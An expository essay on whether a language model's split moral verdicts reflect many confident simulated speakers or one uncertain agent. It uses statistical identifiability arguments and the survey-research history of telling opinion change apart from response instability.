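# Many confident speakers or one uncertain agent: what a language model's split moral verdicts can show

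## What are the two explanations of a split verdict?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People ask such models for moral advice, and researchers study that advice by giving a model the same dilemma many times and counting its answers, which sometimes differ. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) includes a dilemma in which a gang holds hostages who can be saved only by killing the gang's leader. Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation, whether the killing is permissible, and the model answers "permissible" 700 times and "impermissible" 300 times.

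A split verdict has two natural explanations. The model, which learned from the writing of many people, may speak for a different imagined person each time, each with a firm opinion. Or the same adviser may answer every time and be undecided. Both explanations must be stated carefully, because each relies on hidden assumptions about how a state of opinion turns into words.

### How one prompt yields two verdicts

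A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. A sampling step then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the prompt calls for a one-word verdict and the model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.7, about 700 of 1,000 samples will be "permissible". A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 1, the sampling step uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so all 1,000 samples would be "permissible".

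When the model writes some reasoning first, the sampled token that decides the verdict can come before the verdict itself. Suppose 60% of answers open with the hostages' lives and all of these end in "permissible", while 40% open with the wrongness of killing and a quarter of these still end in "permissible". The verdict frequency is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, although no single token was a 70/30 choice. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) allow for this by defining the probability that a model chooses an action as the total probability of all token sequences that express it. There are too many sequences to list, so they estimate the total by sampling answers at temperature 1 and counting how often each action is chosen.

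Differences in wording can also produce a split verdict. Scherrer and colleagues presented each dilemma in six forms, and the average across forms could be 70% because a model approves every time under some forms and less often under others. In the hostage case, all 1,000 samples start from the same prompt, so the split must come from random sampling. With that many samples, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

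Recent models don't usually split their verdicts as evenly as 70/30. Sauter and Schirmer put 302 dilemmas to 22 models, with 60 samples per dilemma, and found that most models lean heavily one way on any given dilemma. Older models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat chose an option between 25% and 75% of the time on many more dilemmas. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran four models three times each on 2,939 dilemmas from an online advice forum. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%, though sampling at temperature 0.4 hides some of the spread. Split verdicts are a minority, but they deserve attention because the dilemmas on which a model's answers varied were also the ones on which edits to the story most often flipped its verdict.

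### The two accounts

On the confident-speakers account, each sample comes from one simulated speaker who is sure of their verdict. The only randomness is in which speaker is sampled. The figure of 0.7 is how often that speaker approves, and no speaker has a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.7.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the speaker idea for pretrained models, which have learned to predict a large body of human text but have had no further training as assistants. It describes a model's output as drawn in two steps. The first step draws a speaker, with certain beliefs, goals and emotions, from among those who might plausibly be writing, and the second draws an utterance from that speaker. The formula does not require the speaker to be confident, so the speaker's confidence is an extra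 assumption.

Kang and colleagues also think the picture fits assistants badly, because later training pushes a model towards a single consistent voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likewise treats the assistant as one of many characters a model can simulate. This makes the confident-speakers account initially more plausible for pretrained models than for commercial assistants. The difference may be small, since a consistent tone of voice does not guarantee a consistent opinion about killing gang leaders.

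On the uncertain-agent account, a single agent produces all 1,000 samples and is unsure whether the killing is permissible. Researchers dispute whether language models have agency, as Scherrer and colleagues note, but this account needs only some stable state that functions as a credence.

This second account predicts nothing without a linking rule, an assumption that connects an agent's credence to the act of giving a verdict. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives a reason not to skip this step by reading token probabilities directly as beliefs, because a model may divide its probability between "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads", which differ only in phrasing and say the same thing about the coin. There are at least three candidate linking rules.

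### Three linking rules

Under the **best-guess rule**, the agent always reports the verdict it thinks more likely to be right. A credence of 0.7 that the act is permissible then yields 1,000 answers of "permissible", and so does a credence of 0.51. An agent that follows this rule cannot produce the hostage result unless something else varies between answers. For instance, its credence might be so close to 0.5 that chance details in its reasoning change which verdict it favors. The 70% would then measure how often those details led to "permissible", and the credence would be nearer to 0.5.

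The rule makes sense because, if a correct verdict earned a point and the agent's credence of 0.7 were accurate, best guesses would score 70% on average. There is also some evidence that capable models can roughly follow it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with the actions they choose when a prompt sets a threshold for acting. The strongest model came closest to switching actions at the instructed threshold. But the hostage prompt sets no threshold, so this evidence is only suggestive.

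Under the **fresh-draw rule**, the agent draws a new verdict each time it is asked, in proportion to its credence, so a credence of 0.7 directly produces the 70/30 split. Psychologists call this probability matching, and people do it even when it makes them right less often. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants guessed the colour of marbles drawn from an urn with 30 green and 10 red. Always guessing green wins 75% of the time and matching wins 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, but matching was the predominant behaviour. By the same calculation, matching gives the agent in the hostage case 58%, compared with 70% for always giving the verdict it favours.

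Language models are poor at matching probabilities when instructed to. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models had to choose between actions with stated probabilities. Whatever the temperature, the frequencies of every open-weight model differed significantly from the prescribed ones at five or more of nine targets. One of these models, Nemotron, chose an action in 56% of its immediate answers when the prompt gave that action a probability of 1 in 100. When models made ten such decisions in a row at unequal odds, the frontier models almost always kept to one action. This counts against fresh draws as a deliberate policy. It counts less against fresh draws as a by-product of sampling, because if the token probability happened to equal the credence, sampling would produce the match without any policy.

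Under the **one-theory rule**, the agent divides its credence between moral theories, say 0.7 for a theory that judges acts by their outcomes and 0.3 for one that forbids killing and torture whatever the outcome. At the start of each sample, it draws one theory at random with those probabilities and answers every question by it. The rule is related to Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that chooses a hypothesis at random according to its probability and then acts as if it were true. On the hostage question alone, the answers again split 70/30, but within any one sample the agent behaves as if it were certain of the theory it drew.

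What further questions can reveal about a model depends on which of these rules one assumes. A second question is enough to show this.

### Marginal and joint distributions

Suppose each sample also contains a second question, whether someone may torture a captured gang member to learn where the hostages are. Suppose too that the agent's credence in "permissible" is 0.7 for each act, and that its first answer doesn't affect its second, even though it can read the first when giving the second. The rules then predict the following percentages of samples.

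| Verdicts within one sample | Best guess | Fresh draw | One theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both acts permissible | 100 | 49 | 70 |
| Only the killing permissible | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Only the torture permissible | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Both acts impermissible | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| *Killing permissible, in total* | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| *Torture permissible, in total* | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The first four rows of each column give a joint distribution, which is the frequency of each combination of answers. The last two rows come from the marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each answer to one question regardless of the answer to the other. (Scherrer and colleagues use "marginal" differently, to mean an average over different wordings of one question.) The fresh-draw and one-theory columns have the same marginal distributions but quite different joint distributions.

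A researcher who knew only the marginals, 70% and 70%, could not infer the joint distribution. If the 30% of samples that forbid the killing are the same ones that forbid the torture, then 70% of samples permit both acts. If no sample forbids both, then 60% forbid one of the acts and only 40% permit both. Any figure from 40% to 70% is consistent with the marginals, and sampling each question separately a million more times would not narrow the range.

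In such a case, statisticians say that the share of samples permitting both acts is not identifiable from the marginals. A quantity or hypothesis is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would single it out. More samples improve precision, shrinking the standard error of 1.5 points, but identifying the share requires another kind of data or an added assumption. Here the data are easy to get by asking both questions in the same sample and counting the combinations of answers. Verdict frequencies on one question likewise cannot distinguish many confident speakers from one uncertain agent, since either account can fit any frequency.

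### Poll or doubt

Researchers already score split verdicts in both ways, and the same split can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, treat repeated verdicts as something close to a poll. They query a model as many times as there are human judgments on a dilemma and measure the gap between the two shares of "acceptable". If 70% of people approved of killing the gang leader, the model's 70/30 split in the hostage case would get a perfect score. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead penalises frequencies near 0.5 as effectively a coin flip. Its decisiveness measure for a single question is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the verdict frequency, so the same 70/30 split scores 0.16 out of 1. Scherrer and colleagues also fall on this side, because they read the spread of answers as the model's own uncertainty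 and expressly do not treat the model as a simulator of people.

The two explanations support different conclusions. If the split is like a poll, three in ten of the simulated people object, and the next question is who they are and whether they resemble any real public. A user who asks once hears from one of these people at random, and that person will have no doubts to report. If the split instead reflects one adviser's doubt, the adviser should tell the user that it is unsure, and more argument might settle its view. In that case, the split doesn't show how many people hold either view.

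The ambiguity predates moral surveys of chatbots. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found it throughout work on text classification, where some researchers treat a model's probabilities as confidence in its prediction and others treat them as a forecast of how human annotators will divide. They recommend using the probabilities to represent human variation and building something separate for confidence. The parallel with moral verdicts is imperfect, because by confidence they mean the chance of matching a correct label, and the hostage dilemma has no agreed correct answer. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) instead ties confidence to human variation by training a model to state lower confidence where annotators disagree. After such training, even an explicit statement of doubt could reflect disagreement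 among people rather than the model's own uncertainty.

Human answers show both disagreement between people and hesitation within one person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of moral choices about who should receive a transplant, separates the two and includes a coin flip among the options. Language models expressed indecision much less often than human respondents did. This doesn't show that the models' splits come from confident speakers, because an uncertain agent that follows the one-theory rule would also have no reason to choose the coin flip.

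### Mixed cases

A language model could also contain several speakers who are each somewhat unsure. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) uses a formula that covers such cases. To find the probability of an answer, it multiplies how often each persona appears by the probability that this persona gives the answer, then adds the results. Suppose two speakers appear equally often, and one approves of the killing with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. The verdict frequency is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as before.

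The variance of the 70/30 verdict in this example is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Differences between the two speakers account for 0.04 of it and the speakers' own indecision for the remaining 0.17, so about a fifth of the split comes from who is speaking. That share would be 100% with fully confident speakers and zero with a single agent that draws afresh. A real model could lie anywhere between, and at different points for different dilemmas. The one-theory agent is hard to place on this scale because all of its variance comes from the draw at the start of the sample, as with confident speakers, yet it is described as one agent in doubt.

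## Why can answers to one question not tell them apart?

Either account of the hostage case can fit any verdict frequency, and the proof takes a few lines. The same proof applies to several popular measures of moral uncertainty in language models, because researchers calculate them from the verdict frequency.

### The proof

Each of the 1,000 samples starts from the same prompt in a new conversation. No sample can influence another, and the model computes the same probabilities every time, so the verdicts are independent draws with a single probability p of "permissible". They behave like tosses of one biased coin. A particular list of n verdicts, k of them "permissible", has the probability

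pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This formula uses only the count, so the order of the verdicts makes no difference. Statisticians call the count a sufficient statistic, meaning that someone who knows it can learn nothing more about p from the full list. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses the same fact to replace sequences of yes/no outcomes with their totals.

Now suppose that simulated speakers produce the verdicts. Speaker 1 appears with frequency w₁ and answers "permissible" with probability q₁, speaker 2 has w₂ and q₂, and so on, with the frequencies adding up to 1. Every sample draws a new speaker, so the probability that a sample gives "permissible" is

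w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + …

The samples are still independent. If the sum equals p, every list of verdicts has the same probability as before. An uncertain agent that draws a fresh verdict each time is a single speaker with w = 1 and q = 0.7. On the confident-speakers account, every q is 0 or 1, and the frequencies of the approving speakers add up to 0.7. Every list of 1,000 verdicts therefore has the same probability on both accounts.

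The w's and q's are therefore not identifiable, because even knowing p exactly would not determine them. The definition of identifiability in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) starts from such exact knowledge. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) works through a similar case, in which different parameter values assign the same likelihood to any given sample. Neither maximum likelihood nor Bayesian inference can then recover the true parameters, even from unlimited data.

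A Bayesian who starts with even odds on the two accounts and expects the same values of p from both will still have even odds after a million samples. The odds can change only if the Bayesian expects different values of p from the two accounts. For instance, someone who assumes the best-guess rule will take a 70/30 split as evidence for speakers, while someone who assumes the fresh-draw rule will keep the same odds.

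The result generalizes to any distribution of speakers' approval probabilities, q, between 0 and 1. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) proves that if each unit supplies at most m yes/no observations, the data depend on such a distribution only through its first m moments, which are the averages of q, q² and so on up to qᵐ. A sample with one question supplies one observation, so the data fix only the average of q, which is 0.7 on both accounts. The average of q² differs, at 0.7 for confident speakers and 0.49 for a single agent that draws afresh, but estimating it takes at least two answers from the same speaker.

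Statisticians commonly handle this problem by assuming a finite number of types or a particular family of curves, according to *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021). Assuming a finite number of types is not enough by itself. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 result that identifying a mixture of m types requires at least 2m − 1 answers from each source. Even two types therefore require three answers from each source, and the hostage question gives only one.

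### Where the variance goes

The variance of the verdicts, 0.21 in the hostage case, divides into differences between speakers and the speakers' own indecision. The earlier example did this for two speakers, and the general formula is

p(1 − p) = average of (q − p)² + average of q(1 − q)

The averages weight each speaker by how often that speaker appears. The identity holds for any mix of speakers whose average q is p, because the q² terms cancel. Here are four ways to arrive at 70%.

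| Who gives the verdicts | Between speakers | Within speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always approve, 30% never do | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 40% always approve, 40% approve with probability 0.6, 20% with probability 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.138 | 0.21 |
| 10% always approve, 90% approve with probability 2/3 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| One agent draws afresh with probability 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The researcher can calculate the total from the verdicts, but not either of its parts. Splitting it would require knowing which speaker gave each answer, and the samples aren't labeled by speaker.

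### More data of the same kind

With a million samples instead of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for p would shrink from about 67.2–72.8% to 69.9–70.1%, but all four rows of the table would still fit the data.

The way the verdicts cluster cannot tell the two accounts apart. It could if a speaker stayed on for several samples in a row, because there would then be long runs of approval, and batches of 100 samples would differ more than chance allows. But each new conversation draws a new speaker, so both accounts predict the same scatter between batches, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. Larger scatter would suggest that p had changed, perhaps because a company had updated its model during the survey. Scherrer and colleagues could not rule out such updates for the commercial models they studied, so they recorded the time of each query.

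Token probabilities don't help either. Some commercial systems report the logarithm of each token's probability, and in the hostage case the logarithm for a one-word "permissible" would be about −0.36, which converts back to 0.7. This saves the researcher 1,000 queries and removes the sampling error. It is still the same number that unlimited sampling would have produced. (If the model reasons before it answers, the tokens of its reasoning carry further information, but the researcher is then no longer relying on verdicts alone.)

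Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that social scientists may mistake a model's output for a Bayesian analysis because token probabilities and repeated sampling resemble the steps of one. In Madden's view, the frequencies show which texts are plausible under the model, and are neither a posterior belief nor draws from a human population. This counts equally against reading a frequency of 0.7 directly as a credence and reading it as a poll, although a model could still contain simulated speakers who don't represent any real population.

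Changing the sampling temperature doesn't distinguish the two views, because both predict the same frequencies. For a one-token verdict, sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If the odds are 0.7 to 0.3 at temperature 1, they become about 8.3 to 1 at temperature 0.4, so the more common verdict rises from 70% of answers to 89%. At temperature 2, it falls to 60%. Someone who believes in confident speakers can say that a low temperature selects the less common speakers less often, and someone who believes in an uncertain agent can say that it makes the agent more decisive. But anyone who reads 0.7 as a credence or as a share of speakers has to explain why temperature 1 should be the setting that reveals it.

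### Entropy

Many studies summarise repeated verdicts by their entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when all answers are the same and highest when all are equally common. For two verdicts, where p is the probability that the model approves, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or 0.88 bits at p = 0.7. Since entropy depends only on p, it can't distinguish accounts that predict the same p. It contains slightly less information than p, because a model that approves 30% of the time has the same entropy as one that approves 70%.

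Scherrer and colleagues built their 2023 survey of moral beliefs around this measure, and wanted to know how much of a model's spread came from differences between their six question forms. One of their measures averages the entropy within each form, and another captures how far the forms disagree. Suppose a model always approves of killing the gang leader under four of the forms and approves 10% of the time under the other two, so that it is nearly certain each time but its opinion depends on the phrasing. Its overall approval rate is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.7, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Of this, 0.16 bits is spread within forms and 0.72 bits is disagreement between them.

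On easy questions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, some of the smallest models gave surprisingly mixed answers, and the separation showed that the causes differed. For three small OpenAI models, the mix arose mainly because their answers changed with the form of the question. Small models from Google and BigScience, a research collaboration that released open models, gave similarly mixed answers to every form. On hard questions, most of the 28 models showed no clear preference, while a group that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 favored one answer, with splits of about 80/20 on average.

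This is the same kind of division as between speakers and within speakers. It works because the researchers know which form of the question produced each answer, but they have no such knowledge about speakers. The method can therefore show that wording explains part of a split, but not what explains the rest. When a model gave no valid answer at all to some form of a question, the researchers entered a probability of 0.5, so maximum entropy may mean that the model refused to choose.

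van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used entropy. They drew 15 samples for each of 200 forum dilemmas at temperature 0.4, allowed five possible verdicts, and divided the entropy by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3.

If 14 of the 15 verdicts on a dilemma agree, the score is about 0.15. If 11 agree and the other four share a different verdict, it is about 0.36. An even split between two verdicts would give only 0.43, because the scale allows for five. DeepSeek's average is therefore about what one dissenting verdict per dilemma would produce, though a few badly split dilemmas among many unanimous ones could also produce it. The scores support a ranking of the four models by how repeatable their verdicts were in this setup. They don't show that DeepSeek is more uncertain than GPT-4.1,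 since it might instead have a more varied set of speakers. The low temperature also reduced all four models' scores.

### Does it help if the split matches a human one?

The confident-speakers account, unlike its rival, may seem to predict that a model's split will resemble the division of opinion among people. Russo and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, using data with 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 dilemmas, about 32 for each.

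The gaps between the human and model shares of "acceptable" were large. Among single models, GPT models had the smallest average gap, about 25 percentage points, but it rose to about 34 points on the dilemmas that divided people most evenly. Models often settled on one verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable". Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 narrowed the gap for every system in the comparison, including GPT-4o-mini, whose gap fell from 34 points to 25.

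If a future model matched people exactly on every dilemma, that would be good evidence that it had learned how opinion divides, but it would not establish that the model simulates the people who hold those opinions. A single agent that takes public opinion as its guide would have a credence of 0.7 wherever 70% of people approve, and it would match just as well if it approved with that probability each time it was asked. A mismatch would not refute the confident-speakers account either, because the speakers need not appear in the same proportions as commenters on one internet forum.

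Russo and colleagues also tested methods in which the source of the split is known. One used a council of different models, each answering as a separate respondent. Its gap from human answers was 22 points, smaller than any single model's. Another method gave each query its own set of moral values, drawn from those people had mentioned when discussing similar dilemmas, and cut the gap to 8 points. Both results show that mixing viewpoints can reproduce a human split fairly well. But the researchers supplied the viewpoints in both cases, so neither result shows that a model without such instructions mixes viewpoints on its own.

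Matching proportions also doesn't show that a simulation is good. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) point out in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* that a simulation could get every average right and still combine opinions in a way that no human population does. They had GPT-5.4 imitate 2,012 respondents to a survey in Singapore, with 30 simulated versions of each. The questions covered immigration and whether various kinds of conduct can be justified. The simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, but the simulated opinions varied too little and combined in patterns unlike the human ones.

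### Unanimous verdicts

Recent experiments on sampling suggest that a unanimous result can be ambiguous, just as a split can. A model that answers "permissible" 1,000 times out of 1,000 may be neither one agent with a firm conviction nor a crowd in full agreement.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, the model chose A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it chose B in all 200 calls. So the model used the percentages only to determine which option was more likely. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave the correct 70/30 split.

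The failure occurs before the sampling step. With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, the model's scores for the two options differed by 14.75 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. By the temperature rule above, restoring the 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

Survey questions gave a less extreme version of the same result. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of people, including their age, sex, income and party, and had it answer opinion questions as those people would. They ran 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each. The answer never varied in 57 of the combinations, and in 80 it was the same in more than 90% of calls. They also compared the model's answers with those of real American respondents on a larger set of 100 questions. They measured the gap by total variation distance, which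 is half the sum of the differences between the shares of each answer and runs from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.46 when the model simulated respondents one at a time, and 0.22 when it was asked directly how the public would divide.

That second comparison matters more for moral verdicts than the experiment with options A and B, in which the prompt gave the model the distribution. In the second comparison, the model had to rely on its training, and it had learned a good deal about public disagreement that did not show up in its individual answers.

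The collapse onto one answer seems to come largely from the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues could track this in OLMo-2 because its developers released a version from each stage of training. The model's average distance from five target distributions was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferred answers and 0.44 after a last stage of reinforcement learning. This comparison is weakened by a difference in prompts, since only the pretrained version received worked examples. The researchers therefore ran another test in which they kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the changes from assistant training to the model's weights. In Qwen2.5, the average probability of the favoured answer rose from 0.59 with none of the changes to 0.85 with all of them.

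The study's title somewhat overstates its results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came within 2 percentage points of the 70/30 target but missed the other four badly. GPT-5.4 came fairly close to the same 70/30 target, giving its favoured option in 77% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one option every time, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 each gave one option in 99% of calls. It is also unclear how well the results apply to moral dilemmas, where nobody tells the model to aim for a particular distribution.

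A frequency near 0 or 1 is hard to interpret because assistant training might have reduced many speakers to one, or taught an unsure agent to commit to its best guess. Either way, a researcher could learn little about conviction or consensus from 1,000 identical verdicts.

### Splits that come from the question

Jang and colleagues also found that they could easily restore the variation by shuffling the answer options, rephrasing the question and moving the description of the person within the prompt. The average entropy of one simulated person's answers to one question rose from 0.145 to 0.562 (in natural units, where an even split between two answers scores 0.69). Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening phrases made almost no difference. On a smaller set of questions, shuffling the options alone produced 60% of the improvement in the match with real respondents.

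With the added variation, differences between the simulated Democrats and Republicans followed the real differences more closely, and the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68. This makes the variation useful for survey research but also easy to mistake for a crowd of speakers inside the model. Jang and colleagues do not know why the order of the options changes the answer.

The hostage prompt never changes, but many published frequencies pool answers to different versions of a question, and the differences between versions can have a large effect on the verdict. GPT-4.1 nearly always repeated its verdict when van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked again in the same way. When they moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which normally holds the developer's instructions, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 39% of a sample of 100.

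## How do researchers tell a divided public from undecided people?

Pollsters and psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. If 70% of the people in a survey approve of a policy, the public may consist of firm supporters and firm opponents, or of people who could each have answered either way. To find out which, researchers usually ask the same people again.

Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, contrasts two readings of a probability. Item response theory models give the probability that a person of a certain ability answers a question correctly. If that probability is 0.7, the "stochastic subject" reading is that each person of that ability has a 0.7 chance of success at every attempt. The random-sampling reading is that 70% of the people with that ability would get the question right and the rest would get it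 wrong, so chance only determines which of them takes the test. The first reading describes the uncertain agent, who draws a new verdict each time, and the second describes a population of confident speakers, whose individual verdicts are fixed.

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch built an influential model on the first reading. His *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* gives each pairing of a person and a question its own probability of a correct answer. The odds of a correct answer are the person's ability multiplied by the question's easiness, so an ability of 2 and an easiness of 1.5 give odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Rasch took no position on whether answers have causes that fully explain them, so a stochastic subject need not contain any real randomness.

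### Wiping Mr Brown's memory

Some experiments can directly measure how likely a person is to give a particular response. In studies of perception, as Rasch points out, a researcher can present the same stimulus many times and count the responses, as long as the repetitions don't affect the person's judgment. This doesn't work for intelligence tests, because people soon recognize the questions.

In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld used a thought experiment to get around this difficulty. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favor of the United Nations, erases his memory of answering because he might otherwise repeat himself, and asks again. Mr Brown isn't certain how he feels, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the share of yes answers gives his probability of saying yes. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick used the story in 1968 to explain what the probabilities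 in their theory of mental tests meant. Another version, instead of erasing his memory, makes many copies of him and asks each copy once.

### What a second interview adds

Nobody can wipe or copy a respondent, so researchers run panel surveys, in which they interview the same people again after a delay. Even two interviews supply what a single survey lacks. If a person approves with probability q each time, and the two answers are independent, the chance that they differ is

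2q(1 − q)

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, use this formula for the expected rate of changed answers. It gives zero for people who always or never approve, and 42% for people who approve with probability 0.7. Suppose 70% of a sample approves in each of two interviews. If the public is firmly divided, the same people approve both times and nobody switches. If everyone is undecided and approves with probability 0.7, then 49% approve twice, 9% disapprove twice and 42% switch.

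Half the switching rate is the average of q(1 − q), the within-person part of the variance. One round of answers could not isolate that part. The four ways of arriving at 70% all fitted the hostage data, but in a panel they would produce switching rates of 0%, 27.6%, 40% and 42%.

Jenke and King list three conditions for such a calculation. Nothing relevant must have changed between the interviews, respondents must not remember the first one, and those who drop out must be as stable as those who stay. The first two are hard to meet together, since a longer gap helps people forget but also gives them time to learn something new.

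### Converse's two publics

The best-known use of this method is a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. It drew on interviews, usually about two years apart, with the same American voters over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third about as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have been more alike after two years than after four. He concluded that one part of the public held an opinion and never changed it, while the other answered at random each time. In the terms used above, q is 0 or 1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second.

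Under the model, anyone who switches sides between the first two interviews must belong to the random group, so their second answers should not predict their answers in a third interview. Those who don't switch include both people with stable opinions and random respondents who repeated an answer by chance. Converse tested this on a question about whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. The predicted correlation between the second and third answers was 0.00 for people who switched and 0.47 for the rest. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

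This fit is impressive, but Converse had picked the question as the one most likely to suit the model. The other questions fitted less well, and he supposed that on those questions a small third group had really changed its mind.

The fit also leaves open what the random group was like. Converse thought its members had never formed an opinion, but he admitted in a footnote that people who understood the question well and were torn exactly evenly would produce the same answers. He thought this absurd, because the question would have had to leave one group completely decided and everyone else perfectly balanced. He also suggested that a slight change in wording could distinguish the two, since it should push finely balanced people to one side while people with no opinion go on answering at random.

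### Vague questions and mixed feelings

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed people's inconsistent answers to vague survey questions and answer options. Because of this vagueness, a person with a steady attitude may give different answers on different days. Achen estimated the size of this "measurement error" and found that it accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in the principal earlier study. On this view, the public is divided, and vague questions make it look undecided.

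Achen's respondents and ambivalent ones can give the same pattern of answers. Someone who favors a policy but misreads the question one time in five will approve in 80% of interviews, and so will someone who feels in favor of it four times in five. Both will change their answer between two interviews 32% of the time. A panel can therefore show that individuals vary in their answers, but not whether the variation comes from their opinions or from the way they report them.

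In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) object that "measurement error" is little more than a name for unexplained variation. They argue that most people hold reasons for both sides of most issues. A question brings some of these reasons to mind, partly by chance and partly because the person has thought about them recently, and the answer is an average of whatever came up. If 80% of someone's reasons favor a policy and only one comes to mind each time, the person will support it in 80% of interviews.

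One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

Zaller and Feldman tested the account with a survey that recorded people's reasons as well as their answers. Interviewers questioned 457 Americans in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June, asking what came to mind on three issues: job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Coders marked each remark as liberal, conservative or neither. Among people who explained themselves just after answering, those whose remarks over both interviews were evenly balanced gave the same answer both times in 50% to 59% of cases, depending on the issue. For those whose remarks all pointed one way, the figure was 87% to 96%. The balanced groups had only 7 to 11 people each.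 The pattern was weaker among people who discussed the issue before answering, which Zaller and Feldman attribute to errors in coding the remarks.

Their most useful result for the present question is that the balance of remarks within a single interview barely predicted whether someone would change sides later. The conflict mostly showed up between interviews, as with the teacher, who sounded sure both times. A researcher who read those two transcripts without the names might well have attributed them to two people with firm and opposite opinions. So if a language model's samples express no doubt, that is only weak evidence that they come from different speakers.

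### Asking again after a few minutes

Jenke and King reopened the dispute with 59 surveys. In most of them, respondents chose between two political candidates described by lists of attributes, answered several similar questions, and then answered the first one again. They had little time to learn anything new in between. The greater worry was that they might remember the first question, but in an earlier study with the same design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer. In a 1948 American panel that asked people for their vote choice twice, one month apart, the rate was between 11% and 33%.

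If vague questions were the main cause, clearer ones should reduce switching. Jenke and King compared four questions from a major American election survey with improved versions. Switching rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for two, and no difference was statistically significant. This counts against Achen's explanation, at least for the kinds of vagueness these revisions removed.

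They also tested Zaller and Feldman's account by asking the same preliminary question before both the first and the second asking, so that it would bring the same thoughts to mind. Respondents still switched answers about as often. The test is limited because a preliminary question controls only one influence on what people think of. Respondents could still have remembered different reasons by chance, and Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the variation to that.

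Jenke and King's own explanation is that human choice has a random component that better questions cannot remove. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote in four contests with those odds. Always choosing A gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of respondents did not always choose A. Across eight such experiments, the average was about half. Jenke and King see this as support for probability matching, the fresh-draw rule applied to people. But respondents could remember their earlier votes, so some may have spread their votes on purpose.

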